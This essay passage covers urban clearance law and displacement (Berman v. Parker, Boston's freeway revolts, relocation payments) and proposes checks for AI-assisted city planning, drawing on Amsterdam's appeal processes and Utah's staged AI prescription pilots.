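The owners of a department store in Southwest Washington, D.C., asked the courts to keep the store out of a clearance project. They argued that the building was neither a home nor a slum, and that the redevelopment agency meant to pass the land to private developers. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the agency and called the courts' role in judging whether a taking served a public purpose "an extremely narrow one".

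The area had 5,012 residents, 97.5% of them Black. Surveys found that 64.3% of the dwellings were beyond repair and 57.8% had outside toilets. The plan reserved at least a third of the new homes as low-rent housing.

The local law, like the 1949 Act, defined neither slums nor blighted areas. A lower court had tried to limit the agency to measures needed to remove and prevent slums, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit and said legislators could decide that a community should be "beautiful as well as healthy". The justices also worried that no agency could redesign an area as a whole if owner after owner could resist because his own building was sound. Their concern about holdouts was fair, but the ruling left courts with little to enforce except payment for property, which most tenants didn't own.

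Courts did more when Congress gave them a rule to apply. Congress had forbidden federal support for roads through public parks wherever there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. In 1971 the Supreme Court relied on this rule when it sent back the approval of a highway through Overton Park in Memphis, and the highway was never built through the park.

Help for tenants also had to come from legislators. The Uniform Relocation Act of 1970 replaced the small payments of the 1960s. In it, Congress declared that displaced people should not "suffer disproportionate injuries" from programmes meant to benefit everyone. The Act covers moving costs and part of the cost of a replacement home for both tenants and owners displaced by federal or federally funded projects. At first it paid tenants' extra rent for up to four years, with a limit of $4,000. If the law had existed in 1958, a West End family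 whose rent had gone up by $30 a month could have received about $1,440.

Even a law written to help the people who lost out missed some of them. In 1987 Congress broadened the definition of a displaced person, partly because the announcement of a project affects an area before the government takes any land. Many West Enders had left during that period. Some states have tried to fill another gap, the trade a business loses by moving. Connecticut lets an independent business claim up to $10,000 for those lost customers.

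Residents in some cities stopped projects altogether. In the "freeway revolts" of the 1950s to 1970s, they campaigned against highways through their neighbourhoods. Massachusetts planned an inner ring road around central Boston and an expressway to the southwest. Black and white residents organised together against the roads, with help from planners. In February 1970 Governor Francis Sargent, who had run the state's road-building department, paused most highway construction in the Boston area and ordered a new study. He cancelled the main planned roads in 1972.

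The pause mattered because the state could still choose something else, and a railway and a park were later built along much of the expressway's planned route. But the state had already demolished hundreds of homes there. The residents also had skilled allies and a governor willing to admit a mistake, advantages that many neighbourhoods in the path of other highways lacked.

### Building checks into an AI system

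The same kinds of check can work for AI. Before anyone runs the system on a particular district, a council could publish how much weight it gives a loss relative to an equal gain, so that nobody can adjust the number to get a favoured plan through. The system should also report the break-even weight. If clearance is worthwhile only when a loss counts for less than 1.67 times an equal gain, councillors can debate whether a loss should count for more than that.

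Comparing several options can change the decision even when the weight stays the same. Suppose the city could repair the district instead, and the 1,000 households would gain 4 units each while the 100 households would lose 5 each. At a weight of 1.5, repair scores 3,250 and clearance scores 1,000, but a system that checked only whether clearance passed would approve clearance. Whoever draws up the list of options has a lot of influence, so residents should be able to add their own plans.

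Contestability is the power of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed or stopped. Amsterdam's parking enforcement is a simple example. Camera cars read number plates, and when parking appears unpaid, an inspector looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. Drivers can see photographs online and have six weeks to appeal. This process suits questions of fact, such as whether somebody was unloading a van.

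Appeals are harder to organise fairly when the dispute is about policy. In 2022, Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants, who pointed out that richer neighbourhoods already report more litter and get better service as a result. A system that changed with every complaint could give residents of those neighbourhoods even more influence. A city could counter this by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

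Interviewees also thought that people struggle to spot a system's general faults from their own case. A family that appeals against the demolition of its home may never learn that the weights were the problem, so residents need a way to challenge the system's rules as well as its individual decisions. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients objected to the whole idea of Smart Check, but they could only advise. Several civil servants wanted elected councillors to debate whether and how the city uses AI. They added that the city had no routine for updating its software when a new council changed policy. If the weights expired after each election, the new council would have to decide whether to keep them.

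*Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) describes four levels of autonomy for a city's AI. The AI can supply figures, propose options for people to choose from, carry out routine tasks while people handle exceptions, or explore new policies while people review the results. Mushkani recommends starting at a low level and moving up gradually, with continued public involvement. The proposal is untested, but it fits what happened in Boston, where the state could still cancel a road but could not bring back the demolished homes. A planning system could release one block at a time for demolition, and only after the city had rehoused that block's residents and checked how they were doing.

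The city should also set aside the money for displaced households before work starts. A promise to pay later can be broken, as was the promise to rehouse the West Enders at rents they could afford.

### Utah loosens oversight in stages

Utah is trying gradual delegation in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the regulator of a profession to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. In October 2026 the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, at a price starting at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It treats only adults, and only with creams and other topical medicines from an approved list. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

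1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule for such pilots, with two doctors approving each prescription at first, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples of at least 10%. A patient who read both would not know how often a doctor checks the AI's work.

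Before the pilot can move on, doctors must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must never miss a "hard stop", a case it has to block or pass to a human, such as a pregnant patient. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and full review by doctors then resumes automatically. The state can end a pilot at any time, and patients keep the right to sue.

These are sensible protections, though a small first stage can easily miss a rare fault. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be about a 37% chance that it affected none of the first 100 patients. Testing on more patients before loosening the oversight would help. A separate pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, partly does this. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the pilot's first 250 requests and more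 than 99% on the next 1,000.

The power to stop an AI pilot has already caused a dispute in Utah. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory.

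The state's answer was reasonable on immediate safety. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. But the board, much like the welfare recipients in Amsterdam, had the expertise to see a problem and no power to act on it. Its objections may still have had some effect. The board now has a working group that meets with the AI office about new proposals, and the state now requires Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before it can move to the second stage.

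A city could copy the stages, the automatic pause and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's rule of requiring more evidence for new proposals when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. It should be careful about copying the agreement rate. Doctors largely agree on how to treat mild acne, so matching them is a fair sign of quality, but an AI that agreed with 95% of Boston's planners in 1955 would have passed the same test and gone on to clear the West End.

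### The law in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear how far a state can go with pilots like Utah's. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar schemes and have not settled who oversees clinical AI either, according to Hooper Lundy. Hooper Lundy also reports that a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. A clearance project could finish demolition in that time, before anyone had to review the waiver.

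Utah's agreements can include restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Most AI rules do less to compensate people who lose out. But restitution to users leaves out other people who can lose, such as a tenant whose block an AI system recommends for demolition.

European data protection law lets people contest significant decisions made entirely by automated means and ask for a human to step in. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions but keeps those safeguards. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when AI has a major effect on people's rights or safety. These rules cover little of city planning, where an official usually signs the final decision. The English planning assistant described earlier works that way, so a resident's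 main protections are still the ordinary planning process and an officer who reads the draft critically.

### Would more checks mean less gets built?

Checks take time, and delay can hurt the people a project would help. Objectors may also be unrepresentative, as they were at the planning meetings in Massachusetts. A city that added every check in this section to every project would probably build fewer homes and push up rents. Slow decisions also hurt residents under threat, as they did in the West End.

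The checks on a project should match the harm it could do. A block of flats on an empty lot forces nobody to move, so a city could approve it under published rules and allow one short appeal. Demolishing 100 occupied homes deserves a slower process, but the city can still set a single deadline and hear all the appeals together. AI could shorten the rest of the work. If a system can compare plans in an afternoon, when staff used to need a month, the city can give residents the time saved to respond and still finish no later than before.

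A legal right to compensation also holds up projects less than a veto does. In the first example, the winners would give up 6,000 of their 10,000 units, and the project could still go ahead. Projects whose losses exceed their gains would stop, as they should. The luxury flats in the earlier subsidy example might have been stopped, since the city's new tax would not have covered the displaced families' higher rents.

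Strict rules will sometimes block a good clearance project, but they are safer than loose rules, which will let through some bad ones. A city can build next year what it wrongly delayed this year, but a neighbourhood rarely recovers once its residents have been scattered. For new homes on empty land, looser rules are better, because a wrong refusal leaves tenants who still have nowhere affordable to live.
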